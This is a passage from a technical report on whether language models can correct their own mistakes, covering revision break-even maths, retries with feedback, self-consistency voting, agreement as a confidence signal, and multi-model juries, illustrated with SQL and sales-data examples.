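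Retrying on a suspicious result can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a shop has no orders for May, a query for May sales correctly returns a blank, but a system that retries until it gets a number will reject that blank.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the accuracy before revision, *f* the fix rate and *b* the break rate. The accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − a)f > ab, which means

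f / b > a / (1 − a).

At *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.05, the fix rate has to exceed 0.20. The requirement rises steeply as models improve:

| Right before revision | f / b must exceed | Fix rate needed if 5% of right answers break |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 98% | 49 | Impossible |

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that when 95% of answers are already correct, a correction round that breaks more than 1/19 of them (about 5.3%) lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) uses the same comparison between answers fixed and answers broken as a rule for whether to run another round.

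More rounds don't remove the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* gives the accuracy after *t* rounds as

aₜ = U − αᵗ(U − a₀),

where U is the limit and α sets the speed of approach. If the fix and break rates stay constant, U = f / (f + b) and α = 1 − f − b. With a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 5%, the limit is 85.7%. A model that starts at 80% rises to 82% and then 83.3%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5% after the first round and keeps falling towards the same limit.

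A system can improve the ratio by revising only the answers that a check flags. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the result for this case. The fix rate *f* becomes the check's recall times the share of flagged wrong answers that revision repairs, and the break rate *b* becomes the false-alarm rate times the share of flagged right answers that revision spoils. If the check has 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and revision repairs half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a fifth of the flagged right ones, *f* is 30% and *b* is 2%. Revision then helps any model below about 94% accuracy. The paper warns, however, that a flag without the correct value adds little, because the model has to find the repair unaided. If the answer depends on an obscure fact the model never learned, it has almost no chance of finding the repair.

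### The early evidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer with no outside feedback. The model answered, wrote a critique of its answer and then answered again. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words:

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two |
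|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after it reviewed its answers once. The researchers think this happened because the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards a different option.

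Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of them used the reference answers to stop revising once the model was right, so revision could never make a right answer wrong. With the same help, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Another reported gain came from a poor initial prompt. On a constrained writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%, but a clearer initial prompt scored 81.8% without revision, and revision then lowered the score to 75.1%.

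The totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, but Reitich works out limits for GPT-4. It had 191 of 200 problems right before the first review and 183 after it, so it broke eight more answers than it fixed. Only nine were wrong at the start, so it fixed between 0 and 9 and broke between 8 and 17. Even if it broke only eight, or 4.2% of its correct answers, it would have had to fix eight of its nine errors to keep the same score.

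Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks using feedback it was prompted to give itself. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for it, or on a few unusually suitable tasks. They also object to comparisons that withhold useful information from the first attempt. For example, if a system shows the model the values in a table's month column only after a failure, part of the gain from retrying comes from seeing those values. Feedback from running the query is fairer, because it isn't available until the first attempt has produced a query.

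All the models in these studies are now old, so the conclusion needs testing on newer work.

### Detecting, locating and fixing errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three abilities that the earlier experiments combined: recognising that an answer is wrong, finding the faulty step, and producing the right answer. Li tested three fairly old models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. The last column, calculated from Li's counts, gives the break rate at which unaided revision would stop helping.

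| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 17 | 137 | 15 |
| Fixed without a hint | 5 | 45 | 43 |
| Fixed with the model's own guess at the faulty step | 8 | 26 | 19 |
| Break-even break rate | 1.1% | 13.6% | 12.2% |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its errors but fixed 29%, presumably because it solved the problem again without first deciding that its answer was wrong. A guess at the faulty step made the two weaker models do worse, perhaps because the guess was often wrong.

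DeepSeek, the most accurate model, also had the lowest fix rate, at 17% against 27% and 29% for the other two. Li suggests that a strong model's remaining errors come from misunderstanding the problem, which is harder to notice on rereading than a slip in arithmetic. If so, self-correction would work less well on database queries, where many errors are misunderstandings. However, the evidence is weak because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the models classified their own mistakes. Li also had the models revise only wrong answers, so the actual break rates are unknown.

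### Answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, offer better evidence that rereading can work. One of their tasks, SAT, gives the model a logical formula and asks for true or false values that satisfy it. Finding the values can be hard, but checking them only takes substituting them into the formula. Another, BBEH, is a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Dividing the published changes by the number of answers that were wrong or right at the start gives these rates:

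| Model | SAT: fix / break | BBEH multiple choice: fix / break |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 12% / 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 20% / 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 0.5% | 11% / 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 0.7% | 27% / 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% / 0% | 25% / 3.5% |

On SAT, every model improved by a statistically significant amount. DeepSeek, for example, went from 78.6% to 92.7%. Current models can therefore correct themselves on at least some tasks. On the BBEH questions, Mistral and Claude got slightly worse, and the others gained between 1 and 6 points.

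Accuracy can also rise even when a model changes many of its right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek fixed 17% of its wrong answers but changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose from 13.5% to 20.0% because so few of its initial answers were right.

Some properties of a data answer, such as whether it is a single number, are as easy to check as a SAT solution. But checking a total from a long table means adding the numbers again, and checking a query means working out again what the question asks. In the SQLens experiment with a basic prompt, self-reflection broke almost as many queries as it fixed, which looks more like the BBEH results.

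### When to accept a revision

A system could try to predict whether a revision will help or harm. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 open-weight models on yes/no reading questions, GSM8K and a test of causal reasoning. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task when the model always accepted its revision. On the reading questions, all five wordings of the revision request lowered average accuracy across 11 models. A neutral wording lowered it least, and pressing harder for a change introduced more errors than it corrected.

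Zhang then trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer alone whether to revise it, using signals such as the model's confidence. The results vary widely:

| Model and task | Keep the first answer | Always revise | Let the classifier decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal reasoning | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

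The classifier helped a lot in the first case but prevented a gain of nearly 28 points in the last. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the tuning and test data were always separate. A company would have to measure the fix and break rates on its own questions before choosing a rule, and those rates could still change with the mix of questions.

The Llama result's starting score of 17.4% is also suspiciously low, since Llama-2 70B, an older but larger model, scored 62% on a sample of GSM8K in 2023. The scoring program may have marked some first answers wrong because it couldn't read them.

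### Format repair mistaken for correction

A retry can raise a model's score without changing its answer. Suppose a model replies that March sales were "two hundred and fifty", and a scoring program that looks for digits marks this wrong. If the model is asked to look again and writes "250", the program marks it right.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent self-correction is of this kind. They split the change in accuracy into the change among answers that the program could read both times, the gain from answers that became readable, and the loss from answers that stopped being readable. As a further test, they took the reasoning the models had already written and forced each one to end with a valid answer, such as one of the option letters. Here are the changes for Qwen3.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in percentage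 points:

| Model size | Total change | Among answers readable both times | Total with a forced valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 |
| 4B | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| 2B | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.8B | +2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |

Most of the apparent gain therefore came from format, though the remaining 5 points for the two larger models may include some real corrections. The researchers found a small real gain on short trivia questions. They also tried two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and found no change among answers that were readable both times, but the data for these models was incomplete.

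Formatting problems can also make revision look more harmful than it is. The 2B model appeared to lose 21.3 points on GSM8K when the prompts let revisions run out of space before the final answer, but it lost 1.7 points with better prompts. Some losses in older studies may have the same cause, although Huang and colleagues did add format instructions to their arithmetic prompts.

Making an answer readable is worthwhile in a working system, but a strict output format achieves this without prompting the model to change a correct answer.

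### Earlier errors in the context

A retry usually leaves the failed attempt in the prompt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this does harm. They gave models a wrong draft, told them to verify it, and asked for a new solution. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and used those models' wrong answers as the drafts.

| Model | AIME 2025 (competition maths): no draft / wrong draft | Game of 24: no draft / wrong draft |
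|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% / 90.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% / 81.7% | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8% / 55.3% | 77.3% / 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% / 31.3% | 78.5% / 43.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9% / 18.8% | 78.3% / 41.6% |

The proprietary models lost far less, and they lost nothing on some of the other competitions. Their small losses could be noise, since the sample has only 13 AIME problems, but the open models' losses are too large and consistent to be noise.

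The researchers also compared the structure of Game of 24 solutions, which are trees of operations, by counting the edits needed to turn one into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were. Explicitly telling the model that the draft was wrong did not eliminate this similarity. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over fresh attempts improved.

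Whether a draft helps or harms a model's answer depends on how it compares with what the model would have written alone. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 solutions written by the weaker Mistral, and Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% as it fixed 32 wrong answers and broke 114 correct ones. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a retry, a check has just rejected the draft, which is a reason to start again without it and keep only the facts learned from the failure, such as the name of a missing column.

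### Retries with complete feedback

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested retries with ideal feedback. Models had to write text that met exact requirements, such as a fixed number of words, and after each attempt ordinary code listed everything that was still wrong. The average success rate after up to eight revisions ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Flash reached only 74.0%. Larger models did not always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%.

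Between 79% and 90% of the failed runs, depending on the type of task, produced an exact copy of an earlier attempt. Deleting the earlier conversation, but keeping the current draft and feedback, made two small models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to write something new, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. Other models sometimes repeated themselves more after the deletion.

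The strongest current models can act on complete feedback, but a database can't provide it for a semantic error because it has no record of what the person wanted. These models are probably held back more by the missing information than by any inability to use it.

### A data system that retries

*ACTS-SQL* (Huang, Song et al., 2026) describes a system that ByteDance runs in its log-analysis service. The system starts with a faulty query and a plan for repairing it. A model can run queries, inspect columns, list possible readings of an ambiguous question and repair syntax errors one clause at a time. The model judges each new query from its result and the earlier steps. If the query looks wrong, the system returns to an earlier point and tries another branch of the plan.

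Going back is useful because successive repairs can build on a bad assumption. In the paper's example, a user wants products whose descriptions contain the word "Electronics". The model assumes the text has to match exactly. It then converts the text to lower case, trims spaces and adds a stricter pattern, but each step keeps the same mistake. The fix is to drop the assumption and search for the word anywhere in the description.

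On real users' questions, the system raised GPT-5's accuracy from 36.77% to 53.61%. Because 63% of the answers were wrong at the start, this gain implies a fix rate of at least 27%. At that starting accuracy, revision raises accuracy if the fix rate is more than about 0.6 times the break rate, so conditions were unusually favourable. Nearly half the answers were still wrong after revision. A model also makes the final judgement, so it could still accept a wrong result that looks normal, such as 490.

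### Training a model to judge its answers

One reply to the pessimistic findings is that most of these models had not been trained to check themselves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own solutions to maths problems were right. A program compared each verdict with the reference answer and rewarded correct verdicts. Half the solutions used in training were right and half were wrong, so a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in the usual way, by rewarding right solutions.

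| Model size | Problems solved: usual training / judging only | Tokens per problem | Correct verdicts on another model's solutions: untrained / usual / judging only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% / 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 | 46% / 46% / 62% |
| 3B | 28.5% / 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 | 60% / 55% / 66% |
| 7B | 38.9% / 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 | 64% / 69% / 70% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, with much less text. This suggests that poor self-checking is partly due to training. But after this training, the largest model's verdicts were still wrong about 30% of the time, only slightly better than after the usual training. The experiment also doesn't measure how often a model corrects or introduces errors when it revises a finished answer. Training models to judge also requires thousands of problems with reliable answers, which databases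 often lack.

### Interrupting the model at the error

The other strong approach is to catch a mistake before the model builds on it. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that reads a model's reasoning as the model writes it and picks out the equations. The program evaluates both sides of each equation, trying sample values for any variables. If the sides differ, it stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty step and adds a short note with the two unequal values. The model then continues. The program doesn't supply the correct result, and it interrupts at most three times per problem.

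The researchers tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, running each one five times:

| Model | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers with an error the program could detect and hardly changed among the rest, which is good evidence that the interruptions caused the improvement. The faulty line stays in the text and can still influence the rest of the answer, but the model has had little chance to build on it when it is interrupted.

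This self-correction uses outside information, so it supports Kamoi and colleagues more than it contradicts them. Like any arithmetic check, it can't detect a number that was left out. If a model adding up March sales writes 100 + 50 + 30 + 70 = 240, the program stops it. But if the model skips Ana's second order and adds up the rest correctly, the equation is true and the model continues.

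## Asking one model several times

A system can ask a model the same question again from scratch instead of asking it to revise its answer. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The replies can differ when the temperature is above zero, but at zero the model always picks the most probable token and so gives much the same reply every time.

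Self-consistency makes use of those differences. The system sends the same prompt several times, extracts the final answer from each reply and returns the most common one. The share of samples that gave this answer is the level of agreement. Here are five invented samples for two questions about the shop's March orders:

| Sample | Total sales, read from the table | Number of customers, by query |
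|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 4 |
| 2 | 220 | 4 |
| 3 | 250 | 4 |
| 4 | 240 | 4 |
| 5 | 250 | 4 |

In sample 2 the model skipped Ana's second order, and in sample 4 it added wrongly. The two errors gave different numbers, so the correct answer, 250, won with 60% agreement. For the other question, the model misread what it should count and wrote `COUNT(customer)` every time, so the wrong answer, 4, won with 100% agreement. Anyone who judged the two answers by agreement would trust the wrong one more.

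More samples don't help with a misreading. As their number grows, the vote converges on the answer the model is most likely to give for that prompt, even if that answer is wrong. If there is only one possible wrong answer and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a vote of five is right 68% of the time and a vote of 15 is right 79% of the time. With a 40% chance, those figures fall to 32% and 21%. But 40% can be enough when the errors are spread over several wrong answers, because the right answer only needs more votes than each of them.

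Some slips don't scatter. Repeated samples would probably confirm Qwen 2.5 32B's habit of counting eleven words as 12.

### Grouping queries by their results

Two correct queries can look quite different. One might use `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)`, while another first builds a list of names without repeats and then counts its rows. Systems therefore run the queries and compare what they return. *ReToolSQL* (2026) gives a typical procedure:

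1. Sample 16 queries at a high temperature.
2. Run them all, and discard any that fail or return nothing.
3. Group the rest by result.
4. Return a query from the largest group, choosing the earliest sample if there is a tie.

Discarding empty results removes many mistakes but also some right answers. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on BIRD and the original Spider benchmark. When the final query returned no rows, the answer was right 3% to 7% of the time on BIRD but 73% on Spider.

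The system also needs a rule for deciding when two results match. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) notes that voting on whole results fails when no two queries return identical rows, or when results differ only in column order. It instead compares individual cells, giving a query credit for each value that other queries also returned. Venkat and Anjali count two results as a match even if one has extra columns. Under this rule, a result of 250 and a result of 4 both match a result containing 250 and 4, but they don't match each other. How results are grouped can therefore depend on the order in which the system compares them, although this hardly affected their findings.

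### How much voting gains

Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *DPC*, sampled five queries for each of the 500 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and compared ways of choosing one. These are the shares of chosen queries that matched the reference answer:

| Choice among five queries | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.0% | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| First that runs without an error | 44.4% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
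| Most common result | 46.4% | 51.2% | 49.4% |
| Best possible choice | 57.6% | 58.8% | 56.4% |

Voting beat a random choice by 9.4 points for the small model and by about 3 for the other two. Most of the small model's gain came from avoiding queries that failed, which takes no vote. On the original Spider, taking the first query that ran did slightly better than voting for both DeepSeek and GPT-5. (An older result, which *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) cites, is a gain of only 0.8% from self-consistency on Spider.)

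The bottom row of the table shows that for 43.6% of the questions, none of GPT-5's five queries matched the reference. Some of those references are certainly wrong, but where they are right, the system needs a better query than any of the five, so no method of selection can help.

On 11% of the questions, the small model wrote a correct query that lost the vote. To recover such queries, the DPC method takes one query from each of the two largest groups and has the model build a small database on which they return different results. The model then solves the question in Python on that database, and the system keeps the query whose result is closer to the Python result. This recovered 21.4% of the cases where the majority was wrong and lost 3.0% of those where it was right, for a net gain of 1.2 points. The same model writes the queries and the Python, so it could easily misread the question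 the same way in both.

The prompt can be varied as well as the random choices. *DeepEye-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to write queries under three different sets of instructions. Voting among the queries gave 71.7% on BIRD, compared with 70.9% for the best single set. At least one query was right for 81.1% of the questions, so the vote did not always select a correct query when there was one.

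These gains are small for the extra computation they require. Venkat and Anjali used about 171,000 input tokens per question for five samples, roughly five times as many as for one. Running the samples in parallel kept the typical wait to 18 seconds. Varadharajan and colleagues built their system around a single attempt because each extra attempt takes more resources on company databases, where the descriptions are longer and the queries slower.

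### Agreement as confidence

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that self-consistency began as a way to raise accuracy, and that people later used agreement to judge how far to trust an answer. A survey, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), recommends comparing query results across repeated runs when a system needs high assurance and has the resources for the extra runs. This works only if wrong answers show clearly less agreement than right ones.

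Venkat and Anjali counted how many of GPT-5.1's five samples agreed with the answer that the user would see. These are the results for 1,424 BIRD questions:

| Samples in agreement | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 970 | 107 | 90% |
| 3 | 95 | 35 | 73% |
| 2 or fewer | 110 | 107 | 51% |

Agreement clearly helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones here. A check that flagged every answer with fewer than four matching samples would catch 57% of the wrong answers, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. The other 43% of wrong answers had at least four matching samples. On Spider that share was 55%, but it is based on only 73 wrong answers. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers work for the company that makes the system and another OpenAI model judged which answers were right.

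A question about how many sites in one state hold a chemical illustrates how a model can repeat a misreading. The obvious query looks for the state in the location column and returns 2, but the correct answer is 213. Staff stopped filling in that column years ago, and the state now appears at the start of each site's code. Every sample could reasonably search the location column and get the wrong answer.

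AUROC makes studies easier to compare because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would get 50%. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) measured it for models that write SQL, and *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) measured it for models that read a table in the prompt.

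| Study | Task | Model | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | SQL, BIRD | GPT-4o-mini | 61% |
| Venkat and Anjali | SQL, BIRD | GPT-5.1 | 72–74% |
| Venkat and Anjali | SQL, Spider | GPT-5.1 | 75% |
| Voss | Reading, TableBench | GPT-4o-mini | 83% |
| Voss | Reading, TableBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% |
| Voss | Reading, TableBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 85% |

Agreement among GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers was a much better guide to correctness when it read tables than when it wrote SQL. This may be because reading tables produces more slips and writing queries produces more misreadings. That explanation is not established, because the studies also used different questions and scoring, and Llama's figure was only about 74% on WikiTableQuestions.

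Agreement with a modest AUROC can be useless as a filter. Richardson measured what share of questions a system could answer if at most 20% of its answers could be wrong. The share was only 1% when the system used agreement among GPT-4o-mini's answers to decide which questions to answer.

Voss also tried varying the input instead of relying on random sampling. The system gives the model the same table in four formats, such as a web page and a comma-separated file, at a temperature of zero. Accuracy was above 85% when all four answers agreed and below 40% when fewer than three agreed. This takes four calls instead of five, and on Llama, combining it with ordinary sampling worked better than either method alone. However, the question's wording stays the same, so the model can misread it the same way in all four formats.

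Agreement can correlate strongly with accuracy even when many unanimous answers are wrong. In the DeepEye-SQL study, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.954 between the two. Their chart plots the average accuracy over many questions at each level of agreement. If accuracy rose steadily from 50% at low agreement to 80% at full agreement, the correlation between these averages and agreement would be almost perfect, yet one in five unanimous answers would still be wrong.

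### The audit of 265,000 samples

Ding's audit, published in July 2026, measured the relationship question by question. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course, whom Ding calls runners, collected the samples. Each runner gave a set of questions to two versions of GPT-4.1, or to one version with two kinds of prompt, and drew 50 samples each time. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

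Ding calculated rank correlations between the level of agreement and whether the majority answer was right. A correlation of 0 would mean that agreement gave no information, and 1 would be a perfect match. The twelve correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, all of them positive but none strong. These are some of the results for the science questions:

| Model | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong answers among those | Correlation |
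|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in writing | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, give or take about eight points. Chance doesn't explain these errors, since on 28% of the science questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer from it with high agreement among the samples.

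Part of the agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, both GPT-4.1 and its mini version still chose D too rarely, whichever answer was listed there. GPT-4.1's majority choice was the same answer across the orders, regardless of its letter, for only 56% of the questions. A question about a sales total has no lettered options, so this part of the problem shouldn't carry over to databases.

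The 48% is therefore a reason for caution about agreement in general, but it isn't an estimate for sales reports. The questions were very hard, some of the answer keys may be wrong, and none involved tables. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, although a smaller test with recorded versions again showed more agreement without more accuracy. GPT-4.1 is also old and doesn't do the long internal reasoning that newer models do.

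A smaller comparison of three newer Claude models, using ten samples on each of 48 science questions, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. With so few questions, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance.

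Agreement did help save money. In a simulation on the stored samples, Ding stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus, which took 60% fewer samples on average and did not change the error rate of the majority answers.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this problem goes away as models improve. They separated errors that vary from errors that repeat. They took a model's answer at zero temperature, drew 15 more samples, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all the samples meant the same thing.

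They counted both kinds in Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. As the models grew, varying errors became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, which makes agreement less useful for finding mistakes. The models are old and the questions ask for facts, so a similar study of database queries could have different results.

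The researchers then tested four kinds of detector on both kinds of error. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| What the detector uses | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of the answer's tokens | 82% | 63% |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 76% | 63% |
| Agreement among samples | 88% | 46% |
| A probe of the network's internal numbers | 92% | 79% |

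Agreement can't detect these errors by definition, because every sample agrees on them. The declines in the other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. These declines suggest that a repeated error also resembles a right answer in the model's probabilities, its own judgement and, to a lesser extent, its internal states.

A different model may not make the same error. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Adding a probe of a second model's internal numbers raised the bottom-right figure in the table from 79% to 87%. Ding found more overlap between models. On the science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, compared with about five expected from how often each model chose each letter. The two results can both be true,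 because Tan and colleagues also counted the questions that Llama answered correctly, and Ding's questions had only three wrong options.

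## Asking several models, and the errors they share

A model that misreads a question will often misread it again on the next attempt, but a model from another company may read it correctly. In cross-model agreement, several models solve the problem separately and the system compares their answers. It can return the most common answer, flag any disagreement, or both.

This works very well if the models' errors are independent, meaning that one model's error makes an error by another no more likely. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time. The chance that at least two of them are right is

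0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896,

so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such models it would be right 94.2% of the time. Unanimous answers would be more reliable still. All three models are right on 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so an answer that all three gave would be right at least 98.5% of the time.

Real models learn from much of the same text, and some questions are hard for all of them. To the extent that they make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than these figures suggest.

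### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers tried the same idea with human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs to the same specification, and a system runs them all and compares their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two early uses. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways switched signals to red when two programs disagreed. Neither system could detect a mistake if both programs made the same one at once.

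Knight and Leveson tested how often that happens. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an older, heavily tested program.

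Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If version *i* fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chances that no version fails and that exactly one fails are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

and the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

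About half of the faults involved two or more versions. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student checked only for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Versions from both universities shared faults, and the student with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

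Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They studied a single problem, and they counted versions as failing together if they failed on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differed. Later accounts, such as *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), attribute part of the overlap to ambiguous specifications, but Knight and Leveson thought that ambiguity caused none of the shared faults. They had rewritten the specification to remove passages that another team had found unclear in an earlier experiment. Nobody clarifies a question like "What were our sales in March?" in this way, so models answering business questions have an additional reason to go wrong together.

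Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors, which wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages. Shape of Code compares the results with those from 1986:

| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
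| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', but in all three languages they failed together far more often than independent programs would. The nearly identical counts in the three languages may mean that programs in all of them failed on much the same inputs. If so, asking for the calculation in a different language does little to avoid shared mistakes.

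### A jury of models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence for cross-model agreement. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing one. Self-consistency took the most common answer. In self-scoring, Qwen marked each of its own solutions from 0 to 10, and the system chose the one with the highest mark. For the jury, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once, without seeing Qwen's solutions or one another's. The system then chose the Qwen solution whose answer matched those of the most jurors.

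| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Jury | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
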